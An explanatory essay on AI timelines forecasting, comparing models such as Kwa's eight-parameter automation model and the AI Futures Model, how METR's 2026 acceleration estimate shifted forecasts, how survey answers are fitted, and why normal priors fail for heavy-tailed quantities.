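Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, thought the AI Futures Model had become too complicated to trust. It had 33 parameters, and changing one of them, which controls how superexponential the time horizon's growth is, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubted that anyone could estimate this parameter well, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

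Kwa's alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has eight parameters and leaves the time horizon out. The fraction f of AI research that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. Humans do the rest, and AI is so much faster at its own share that only the human part takes time. Research labour therefore speeds up by a factor of

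$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

which is 2 at half automation and 100 at 99%. Faster research improves algorithms, better algorithms raise effective compute, and higher effective compute raises f. Kwa deliberately left out superexponential growth in the horizon and never let f reach 1.

All the parameters have *triangular* distributions, whose density rises in a straight line from the minimum value to a peak, then falls in a straight line to the maximum value. The range for automation in January 2026, for example, was 25% to 50%. Kwa called the ranges educated guesses, and the exercise took about 15 hours. The median date for 99% automation of AI research was 2032.

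Kwa used triangular distributions, which have no tails and so give no probability to values outside the stated range, and drew the parameters independently. Both choices make late dates rarer, which weakens Kwa's conclusion that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or is deliberately slowed. Kwa argued that dates after 2036 would need both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. Slow automation means that effective compute must grow more than about 37-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%. If the distributions are symmetric, the probability of this is about 10%, and the probability of a diminishing-returns parameter above 0.9 is about 4%. With independent draws, both happen in 0.4% of runs. With the correlation of 0.7 that Lifland and Jurkovic used for their seven gaps, the figure would be about 2.5%.

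The median is much less sensitive to these choices. Kwa replaced 33 parameters with eight, used triangular distributions with hard bounds, and removed the time horizon, but still got a median of 2032, the same year Lifland got for a somewhat easier milestone.

The table lists some of the changes in these models by how far they moved a median.

| Change | Movement of the median |
|---|---|
| Distribution on α instead of a fixed 10% (May 2025) | 1 month |
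| Distribution on the share of progress due to software (May 2025) | 2 to 3 months |
| Bug in the speed-up from AI research (disclosed December 2025) | About 9 months |
| Better treatment of diminishing returns (May 2025) | 8 to 13 months |
| New model, mainly its treatment of AI research (December 2025) | 3 to 5 years |
| Growth parameter in the AI Futures Model, across its range | Up to 21 years |

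The equations and central estimates therefore affect the median much more than the shapes of the priors do. A forecaster with a week to work on a model like this should spend very little of it choosing between a lognormal and an inverse Gaussian, unless the question is about the tails. One such question came up in November 2026.

### When the data fall in the tail

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

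Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the assessment to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026.

The forecasters changed their predictions sharply. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make all human AI researchers obsolete, would arrive before 2029. All of them now expected one in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

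The updated model kept the original priors and discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate, which is a brute-force way to apply Bayes's rule. The remaining runs had a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Requiring the runs to also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May made the dates later, because it ruled out many of the runs with the fastest growth. A much simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on whether it included uncertainty about its parameters.

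The shapes of the priors have more influence here than they did on the original median. Fewer than one run in 25 had reached a speed-up of 1.7, and those runs tend to combine unusual values of several inputs. Similar-looking distributions can give such values different probabilities, as the lognormal and the inverse Gaussian did for doubling times under a month. Thinner tails would have left fewer runs that reached 1.7, and probably different ones.

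An observation this surprising is also evidence against the model itself. Suppose a forecaster had held a 10% suspicion that the model was badly wrong about AI research, and thought that a better model would have given a 30% chance to what METR found. If the existing model gave it 4%, her suspicion should rise to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.04} \approx 45\%$$

Filtering the runs can't make this correction, because every run uses the same equations. Lifland and colleagues then looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusions.

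In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) tried to work out which part of the feedback loop people had misjudged. He thought the clearest error was that he had underestimated how much useful research labour a given improvement in AI provides. He changed his mind less about whether that labour would run short of computing power for experiments. A twofold speed-up rules out the strongest versions of that worry, but the shortage could still arrive later. He therefore updated strongly towards AI research being automated soon, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence.

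The surprise also came on the early side, where the forecasters had allowed least for error. When Lifland and Halstead allowed for unknown faults in the model, they moved their medians later. That had worked for the *AI 2027* model, whose known mistakes had mostly made its forecasts too early. But an unidentified fault could push the date either way, so allowing for it should have raised the chance of very early dates as well as very late ones.

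## The shapes forecasters publish, and how surveys are fitted

When forecasters publish percentiles, readers can easily check how far the forecasts are from a normal distribution. The first three rows of the table give the AI Futures Project's forecasts for the Automated Coder, from its August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The other two rows come from Ord's Forethought essay, published earlier that year, and give Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts and Ord's own forecast for transformative AI. The last two columns give the 90th percentile of a normal and a lognormal with the same 10th percentile and median as the forecast.

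| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Normal's 90th | Lognormal's 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Jan 2027 | Nov 2027 | Apr 2030 | Sep 2028 | May 2030 |
| Halstead, Automated Coder | Jan 2027 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2050 | Jan 2031 | Aug 2040 |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | Jun 2027 | Jan 2030 | Oct 2070 | Aug 2032 | Aug 2040 |
| Kokotajlo, top-expert AI | 2027 | 2030 | after 2050 | 2033 | 2042 |
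| Ord, transformative AI | 2029 | 2038 | 2126 | 2047 | 2074 |

All five forecasts have an early peak and a long right tail, and the normal misses the 90th percentile of every one. It misses Lifland's by 38 years. His 10th percentile is 31 months before his median, but his 90th, October 2070, is almost 41 years after it and 20 standard deviations above the mean of the fitted normal. Kokotajlo's August forecast is the least skewed of the five, but the normal still assigns a probability of only about 1 in 10,000 to dates after April 2030, compared with his 10%. The lognormal reproduces his forecast almost exactly, but its 90th percentile is 9 years too early for Halstead and 30 years too early for Lifland.

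Fitting the normal to the median and the 90th percentile instead would shift the error to dates before the median. For Ord's forecast, this requires a standard deviation of 69 years, which puts 43% of the probability before 2026.

The August forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before August, the group hadn't been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing development. A forecast that allowed for this would need an even longer right tail.

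### Newer forecasts, and later ones

Some of these dates are already outdated. By August, Kokotajlo's median for top-expert AI was less than two and a half years away. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the probability of its arrival before 2028 as high as 65%, which places the median in 2027 and leaves very little time between the forecast and the median.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, read the same evidence more cautiously and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. He also warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, because small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift the date a lot.

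The Metaculus community forecast for AGI, as presented in Ord's essay, is very broad and has the same early peak and long tail as the individual forecasts. The average forecast wait on the platform fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period, so the expected date moved about 40 years earlier.

The shape was already common in 2023. That year Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but Ord points out that the three curves overlap considerably and have the same shape, stretched by different amounts. Since then Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier. In Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading forecasts, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

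Skewed forecasts are easy to misread because anyone who pictures a bell curve will take the most likely year for the median. The reception of *AI 2027* showed this. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the scenario in the year they thought most likely, and later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were somewhat later. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began drafting in January 2024, but had moved to 2028 by publication.

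### Ord's argument from disagreement

Ord thinks everyone should have a broad distribution of roughly this shape, mainly because well-informed people still disagree. If your range is narrow, you are giving very little probability to some of your peers seeing things more clearly than you do, although among real peers that happens half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all of their evidence. He adds that many of them have broad distributions themselves, including Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines. Ord thinks averaging the three remote-work forecasts from 2023 would be a reasonable approach.

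The most useful reply came from a commenter who gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. Deferring to other experts made the commenter's distribution a bit wider and its median a bit later, but it also raised the probability of very short timelines, so it changed little in practice. The commenter usually states figures closer to their view before deferring, to avoid "deference cascades". Avoiding these cascades is a good reason to publish a narrower distribution than the one you believe. If all forecasters averaged in each other's views before publishing, their forecasts would repeat one another, and their agreement would no longer be evidence of anything. Publishing a narrower distribution doesn't conflict with Ord's argument, which is about what to believe.

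The people who disagree may also not be peers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. These results are a reason to weight the groups unequally and to shift the average earlier. They are much weaker evidence about the late tail, since we can't tell from 18 months of data who is right about the 2040s.

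Some of the disagreement is about which event to forecast. Ord's examples of a transformative threshold include AI that could take over if misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. Readers objected that these could happen years apart, so each would need its own distribution. Ord agreed, but replied that precise definitions cause distortions too. For instance, a forecast for "99% of fully remote jobs" depends heavily on how hard the last 1% is, which has little to do with why people want the forecast.

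Disagreement over a single event has lasted too. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report should not have changed the forecasts of people with long timelines by much. Many of them accept that AI may soon automate AI research. They doubt the next step, to AI that beats experts at everything, because they expect it to require data from fields outside AI research. METR's report did not cover that step. Even Kokotajlo and Lifland, who work together and use the same model, haven't converged. When a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed this out, a member of their group agreed that it was somewhat concerning.

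Ord's argument for broad distributions therefore holds up fairly well against the replies. The skew has other causes, mainly that growth in the inputs to AI is uncertain and slowing, and also that AI can't arrive in the past.

### Which family fits

The LessWrong thread *What's a good probability distribution family (e.g. "log-normal") to use for AGI* discusses which standard distribution best fits AGI timelines. One commenter called the lognormal a good first guess, but said its tails are too small at both ends and offered three alternatives.

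The *Erlang* distribution describes the wait for a fixed number of breakthroughs, k, that arrive one after another at a constant average rate. When k = 1, it is the exponential distribution. The Erlang's right tail is too thin for most of the forecasts above. Its 90th percentile is at most 3.3 times its median, but Lifland's 90th percentile is 13 times his median when both are counted from August 2026. Only Kokotajlo's Automated Coder forecast, at 2.9 times, fits within that limit.

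The *log-logistic* distribution resembles the lognormal but has heavier tails. It wouldn't fix the errors in the table, because both distributions are symmetric on a logarithmic scale. In both, the ratio of the median wait to the 10th percentile equals the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median, so if they have the same 10th percentile and median, they also have the same 90th percentile. The log-logistic's heavier upper tail only makes the percentiles above the 90th later.

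The *Fréchet* distribution describes the largest of many independent quantities whose own tails follow a power law. It would suit AGI if many ingredients were needed and each might take extremely long, because AGI would arrive only when the last one was ready. It is skewed to the right even on a logarithmic scale. Fitted to Ord's 10th percentile and median, it has a 90th percentile 106 years away, close to the 100 he stated. For Halstead it gives 2064, 14 years later than stated, and for Lifland 2057, 13 years earlier than stated.

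Another answer proposed simply a mixture of lognormals. This can match nearly any of these forecasts, at the cost of more numbers to choose.

One participant wanted a much thinner late tail, with probabilities of 10% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040. They argued that the risk of AGI is proportional to available computing power, which grows exponentially, so near-certainty comes only a few years after the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Someone else replied that the growth rate is very uncertain, and that averaging over many possible rates gives a much wider distribution, which makes 99% by 2040 look too high. The reply seems right. Uncertain growth in effective compute lengthened the waits calculated earlier for the same reason.

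### What a bit of log score is worth

The answer that listed the alternatives also includes a guess that the best possible forecast, based on hardware, economics and algorithms, would beat any simple curve by only about "1 to 2 bits" of log score.

A forecast's *log score* is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

$$\text{score} = \log_2 p(\text{outcome})$$

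A probability of 1/2 scores −1, a probability of 1/4 scores −2, and certainty in the right answer scores 0. One forecast beats another by one bit if it gave the outcome twice the probability. The guess in the thread therefore means that the best forecast would give the true date two to four times as much probability. That is a considerable advantage, like giving the right year 10% or 20% instead of 5%.

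Kokotajlo's forecast for top-expert AI can show how much error a badly chosen distribution shape introduces. Ord split the forecast's probability by US presidential term. The table compares the resulting probabilities with those from a normal and a lognormal distribution, which both give a 10% chance of arrival within one year of March 2026 and a 50% chance within four.

| Arrival | Kokotajlo | Normal | Lognormal |
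|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 31% | 38% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 58% | 31% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 11% | 13% |
| Later | 24% | 0.2% | 18% |

If the AI arrives between 2029 and 2033, the normal scores 0.7 bits better than Kokotajlo's own forecast, because the normal puts more probability on those years. If the AI arrives after January 2037, the normal scores 7 bits worse. When all four cases are weighted by Kokotajlo's probabilities, the normal's expected score is about 1.4 bits worse than his forecast's, and the lognormal's is about 0.04 bits worse.

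By the thread's figure, a perfect forecast would gain 1 to 2 bits over a simple curve, and most of that gain would have to come from knowing more about AI. A forecaster loses very little by expressing her existing beliefs as a lognormal, at least when the question is as coarse as which presidential term an event will fall in. If she uses a normal instead, she can lose as much as a perfect forecast would gain.

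### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Kokotajlo and Ord drew whole curves. Most surveys ask experts for only a few points. The analyst then chooses a distribution to fill in the rest, and the experts never see it.

The largest such survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each respondent gave three points on a cumulative distribution. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone, and the other half gave its probability at three fixed horizons, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The analysts fitted a *gamma distribution* to each person's three points and then averaged the fitted probabilities year by year. The gamma is the Erlang with k allowed to be any positive number, so it can't go below zero and is skewed to the right.

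The survey asked about full automation in two ways. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. These were the median answers of the people who had to name years:

| Probability | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
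| 10% | 5 years | 40 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 70 years |
| 90% | 50 years | 100 years |

A gamma fits the answers about tasks well. If we fit one to the first two answers, its 90th percentile is 53 years, compared with 35 for a normal and 80 for a lognormal. The answers about occupations are evenly spaced, so a normal with a mean of 70 years and a standard deviation of 23 fits them exactly. These are medians of separate answers, and few individuals may have given evenly spaced answers. Still, a normal is more plausible here than anywhere else in AI forecasting, because the median is so far away that only about 0.1% of the curve lies in the past.

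*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines the individual responses from 2023. A gamma distribution has two parameters, so it can pass through any two of a person's three points but usually not the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted gamma gave 99.98%, which is 777 times the respondent's odds.

The cause was partly the measure of fit. The original analysts minimised the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the fitted ones. On that measure, turning 90% into 99.98% is no worse than turning 50% into 60%, since both are off by ten percentage points. Adamczewski recommends log loss, which applies the log score to each of the three points:

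$$L = -\sum_i \left[\,p_i \log \hat p_i + (1-p_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\,\right]$$

Here p is the stated probability and p̂ the fitted one. This measure penalizes the error at 90% about 26 times as much as the error at 50%. Minimizing squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses, and the poor fit was always at the 10% or 90% point, never at the 50% point.

These errors barely affected the survey's aggregate curve. Adamczewski tried log loss, two other standard families (the Weibull and the generalised gamma), and flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly, and none of them changed the aggregate much. He doesn't fully understand why, but suggests that most of the original fits were good enough. Averaging also reduces the errors. If 15% of the fitted curves are off by ten percentage points in the same direction, the average moves by only 1.5 points.

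He still objects to imposing a distribution family without a reason, and says the original analysts never justified the gamma. An analyst would have a good reason to impose a normal, for example, if experts think of a quantity "as a sum of many small independent contributions", or ought to, and he would allow this even where the normal contradicts their answers. He knows of no comparable argument for AI timelines. The central limit theorem applies to sums of this kind, and arrival dates mostly aren't such sums.

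### Framing and averaging matter more

The wording of the question had a much larger effect than the choice of distribution family. Respondents asked to name a year put a 50% chance of automating all tasks 20 years away, while those asked for a probability gave 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the published median from 2047 to 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Adamczewski regards them as two framings of one question and combines them. He also found that, of seven papers citing either result, six reported only the earlier date and one reported both.

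How analysts combine respondents' answers matters about as much, and can determine whether the result looks like a bell curve. The table shows when the aggregate probability reaches 20%, 50% and 80%. The first two rows use gamma fits and the mean of the probabilities, as the original analysts did. Adamczewski's recalculation of the occupations median is six years earlier than the published one. The last row is his own version, which uses flexible curves and the median respondent.

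| Aggregate | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The gap after the median is 4 times as long as the gap before it in the first row, and 12 times as long in the second. In the last row, the gaps are 25 years before the median and 30 years after it, and a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 33 years would match all three dates to within about three years. Much of the skew in the headline results therefore comes from averaging the forecasts of people who disagree. When the forecasts are combined by taking the mean, a minority who think full automation is close to impossible can keep the aggregate probability low for centuries. By 2500, most of the fitted curves for occupations are near certainty, but the few that aren't keep the average below 80%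 until 2843.

The mean of the probabilities is a mixture of all respondents' distributions, so it includes their disagreement as uncertainty. Ord recommends this approach for an individual's beliefs. The median describes a typical respondent and leaves out most of the disagreement. Adamczewski chose the median for convenience, has very low confidence that it is an improvement, and advises showing the range of opinion next to it. For full automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

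Adamczewski couldn't use the other obvious methods. Averaging the years fails because a few people gave enormous numbers; the mean answer for a 90% chance of automating all occupations was about a million years. The geometric mean of the odds gives more weight to confident forecasts than the ordinary mean does. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, it gives 1.0%, while the ordinary mean gives about 5%. But many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer forces the whole result to 0% or 100%. Capping the extreme answers avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. Adamczewski had to cap answers at 10% and 90% to get roughly the ordinary mean, which is an odd choice because the survey asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10% and a 90% chance.

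The survey's dates are also getting old. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, timelines for automating all tasks shortened by about 30%, and in April 2026 Sarma and colleagues were still citing the 2023 round. A newer figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters, surveyed in April and May 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Comparing this date with the 2047 median from 2023 can't show whether expert opinion has changed, because the new definition covers less work and allows a higher cost but demands more skill, and a change of wording alone could move the 2023 median by decades.

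## Where a normal prior fails on heavy-tailed quantities

Forecasts of dates that turn out wrong are usually off by years or decades, but the cost of an accident, or the speed of AI research once AI does most of it, can be a hundred times the forecaster's best guess. A normal prior gives such values almost no probability, even though they can make up much of the expected cost of an accident.

### How fast the tail falls

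The *tail* of a distribution is the chance of exceeding a large value x. For a normal centred on zero it shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2σ²), which is faster than exponentially, so the normal is thin-tailed. For a lognormal it shrinks roughly as e^(−(ln x − μ)²/2σ²), which is much slower. A *power law* is slower still:

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for } x \ge x_{\min}$$

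The number α is the *tail exponent*, and a lower exponent means a fatter tail. Doubling x divides the remaining probability by 2^α, however large x already is. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite if α is 1 or less. (Some papers quote the exponent of the density, which is larger by one. The exponents below are all tail exponents.)

The table also includes *Student's t*, a symmetric bell-shaped curve with power-law tails. Its tail exponent equals its degrees of freedom, a parameter set to 3 here. The lognormal's logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, and the power law has an exponent of 3.

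| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal | Student's t | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 34 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 620 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 | effectively zero | 1 in 590,000 | 1 in 760,000 | 1 in 90,000 |

A normal distribution gives a slightly higher chance than Student's t of an outcome at least two standard deviations from the mean, but less than 1/5,000 of the chance of one at least five away. Somebody who checks a normal only against ordinary outcomes would therefore have no reason to suspect that it underestimates extreme ones.

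### Not knowing the spread

A forecaster can justify the normal's thin tails only if she knows the standard deviation. If she has to estimate it, she should average over all the normals that might be right. That average has thicker tails than a single normal, because the wide normals supply nearly all the probability far from the centre.

Suppose the quantity really is normal with a known mean μ, and she has seen n independent values whose average squared distance from μ is v. With the usual prior for an unknown scale, proportional to 1/σ, the density for the next value is

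$$f(y) \propto \left(1 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{n v}\right)^{-(n+1)/2}$$

If a quantity is normal with a known mean, but its standard deviation σ has to be estimated from n observations, the forecast for the next value follows a Student's t distribution with n degrees of freedom. After three observations, the chance that the next value lies more than five estimated standard deviations above the mean is 1 in 130. After thirty it is 1 in 86,000, which is 40 times the chance under a normal with a known σ. A forecaster who calculates σ from her own 80% interval and then uses a normal treats σ as known exactly, usually without any observations.

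### Weitzman's infinite loss and Nordhaus's reply

The economist Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) shows how much a heavy tail can matter. Weitzman averaged the upper-end estimates from 22 studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. After a rough allowance for gases that warming itself would release, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He stressed that these numbers were crude, but his theoretical argument didn't depend on them.

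Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, let Y be its logarithm, and let η measure aversion to risk. In a standard economic model, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), or e^(−ηY), because it helps most when people are poor. The expected value of a guaranteed extra unit is therefore proportional to

$$E\left[e^{-\eta Y}\right] = \int e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy$$

If Y is N(μ, s) with s known, the expected value of e^(−ηY) is e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. If s has to be estimated, the density of Y is a Student's t. As y becomes very negative, this density shrinks only as a power of y while e^(−ηy) grows exponentially, so the expected value is infinite for any finite amount of data. Taken literally, this result implies that people should give up almost anything today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman avoided this by putting a finite but very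 large value on the survival of civilisation, and the answer then depended heavily on that value.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result needs "very strong assumptions". His draft *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) first criticizes the utility function. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when the chance of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000, which nobody would accept. He also argued that possible warming has a limit. Ice-core records suggested an upper bound of about 12°C per doubling of CO₂, and any firm bound removes the infinity.

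An unbounded tail makes expected utility infinite only if it is fat enough. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of today's level is proportional to c^α. The density is then proportional to c^(α−1) and utility to −c^(1−η), so their product is proportional to c^(α−η). The integral of this product down to zero, and therefore expected utility, is finite whenever η is less than α + 1. To estimate α, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For ten-year falls of at least 15%, he found an exponent of 4.2. With an exponent of 3, expected utility would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he thought was more risk aversion than people normally show. But for falls of more than 70%, his estimate was 2.4, give or take 0.75, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia.

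Nordhaus seems right about the infinity, which comes from combining an unbounded loss with a utility function that nobody would apply to losses that extreme. But he agreed that tails could strongly affect policy even if nothing is infinite, and he included "robotic enslavement" among the other unlikely events that deserve attention. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their particular form. The basic idea, which survives the criticism, is that if nobody knows the spread, the expected loss depends mainly on the far tail and on the worst loss the analyst allows, and past experience provides little evidence about either.

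### Averages settle slowly and records get broken

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo argue in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) that forecasting an average is pointless in practice when the tail exponent is 2.5 or less. Their main reason is that the sample average approaches the true mean very slowly, because a few rare values determine that mean. Cirillo repeats the rule in his section of the review *Forecasting* (2020).

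Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, estimates that matching the reliability of an average of 30 normal observations takes 120 observations from a Student's t with three degrees of freedom, or 543 from a power law with the same exponent. These figures look too high, because they come from an approximation that doesn't follow from his definition. The convergence rates he tabulates imply about 45 and 60 observations, respectively. The problem becomes severe only with fatter tails. With an exponent of about 1.13, which corresponds to the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, millions of observations are needed.

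A small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution usually underestimates the mean. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) notes that with the 80/20 power law, 92% of observations fall below the true mean. An organisation could have many minor accidents in a row and underestimate the average damage an accident causes.

Past extremes are also a poor guide to future ones. The book gives the example of an engineer who designs flood defences for the worst flood on record, although that flood must have exceeded an earlier record. Under a normal distribution, the next record is usually only slightly worse. If the old record is three standard deviations above a mean of zero, a value that beats it is on average 9% larger. Under a power law with exponent α, a value that beats the old record is on average α/(α − 1) times as large, which is 1.5 times for an exponent of 3 and 4.3 times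 for an exponent of 1.3.

Taleb proposes estimating the tail exponent from the data and calculating the mean from that exponent. This makes better use of the data than averaging does, provided the tail is a power law.

### Lognormal or power law?

It is hard to establish that a quantity follows a power law. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) tested 24 data sets suspected of following power laws, including deaths in wars and terrorist attacks, the sizes of blackouts, and the populations of cities. A power law was plausible for 17 of them, but the tests ruled out a lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of files sent over the web. The evidence for a power law was convincing in only one case, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*.

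Their tests on artificial data show why. With 100 observations or fewer, they couldn't reject a power law even when the data came from a lognormal or an exponential. The lognormal and the power law in the table above have nearly the same chance of exceeding ten standard deviations, but their chances of exceeding fifty differ by a factor of eight. The choice between them hardly matters to somebody who only needs to describe the data, but Clauset and colleagues warn that two curves that fit the data equally well can lead to enormously different predictions about rare events beyond it.

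### Evidence from project overruns

Projects offer many more observations than catastrophes do. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, while the mean project cost 1.8 times the estimate. In the worst case, a small job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

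Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the cost ratio followed a power law with an exponent of 1.3. That fit implies that about 12% of them cost more than ten times the estimate. The exponent was 1.6 for the amount of work (158 projects) and 2.3 for the schedule (962 projects). Among projects that ran at least 8% late, the schedule fit implies that 24% took more than twice as long as planned and 3% took more than five times as long.

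Flyvbjerg and colleagues used the methods of Clauset and colleagues and rejected the lognormal for costs. Their evidence is good but not conclusive. They fitted the lognormal to the far tail using only about 100 projects, and their direct comparison of the lognormal and the power law included every overrun, although the power law fits best above a ratio of 2. They also mention an earlier study that found schedule overruns to be lognormal, but it covered only 106 software projects at one company, a sample that could hardly settle the question.

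They attribute this to dependencies between the parts of an IT system, which let one fault set off a chain of others. They simulated projects with 300 components, in which one component overran and passed the overrun on to everything that depended on it. The total costs roughly followed a power law. The simulation is weak support, because they gave two components very many dependents and allowed the first overrun to be as large as the largest in their data. Still, cascades are a worse version of the problem with sums of development stages, where shared causes already undermined the case for a normal distribution.

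The finding carries over to AI research milestones only in part. It supports treating delays as multiples of the planned time, with a long late tail, but I wouldn't use the same exponent. An IT project has a plan and usually a known method, while a research goal may have neither, which suggests a fatter tail. The data also excluded cancelled projects, and research goals often fail altogether. But an AI milestone needs only one team to succeed. If three independent teams each had a 24% chance of taking more than twice as long as planned, all three would do so only 1.4% of the time. A shared obstacle, such as a chip shortage, would raise that towards 24%. Overruns also give no information about milestones that arrive early, which has recently been the more common surprise in AI.

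### Which AI quantities are most at risk

A normal prior is probably least suitable for losses from AI incidents. The record of large AI losses is short, so the closest evidence comes from other disasters. Clauset and colleagues estimated power-law tail exponents of 1.3 for the number of customers affected by blackouts, 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks and 0.7 for deaths in wars relative to population. These exponents are uncertain, and a lognormal was plausible for all three. Even so, copies of the same AI model share its faults, so one fault could cause many losses at once.

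The effect of AI on economic output becomes more dangerous to forecast with time, because errors in a growth rate compound. Taleb and colleagues show that if a growth rate r has an exponential distribution, the level it produces follows a power law. Suppose AI adds a constant amount to annual growth, and the forecaster's distribution for that amount is exponential with a mean of 5 percentage points. After t years the chance that output is more than x times what it would otherwise have been is

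$$P(e^{rt} > x) = x^{-1/(0.05\,t)}$$

After ten years, the exponent is 2, the median effect is a factor of 1.4, and the mean is a factor of 2. After twenty years, the exponent is 1 and the median is a factor of 2, but the mean is infinite. Physical limits would prevent an infinite mean, so the calculated mean would depend on where she set those limits. A normal prior on the growth rate is less extreme, since it makes output lognormal. A normal prior placed directly on output twenty years ahead would miss most of the upside.

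The speed of research after automation has a similar problem, because Thomas Kwa's formula for the speed-up, 1/(1 − f), divides by the share not automated, which can be close to zero. If the automated share f were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of a speed-up greater than x would be 1/x, a power law with an infinite mean. Weitzman cites a climate model of the same form, in which each doubling of carbon dioxide causes 1.2/(1 − g) °C of warming, where g is the strength of the feedbacks. Raising g from 0.88 to 0.947 raises the warming from 10°C to almost 23°C.

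The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI at Anthropic in October 2026 corresponds to 41% automation (f) in Kwa's formula. Adding ten percentage points to f would raise the speed-up to 2.05, so a moderate error in f does little harm for now. At 80% automation, the same addition would double the speed-up from 5 to 10. Shortages of computing power for experiments may cap the speed-up well below those levels, and a forecaster who expects this should include the cap in her model.

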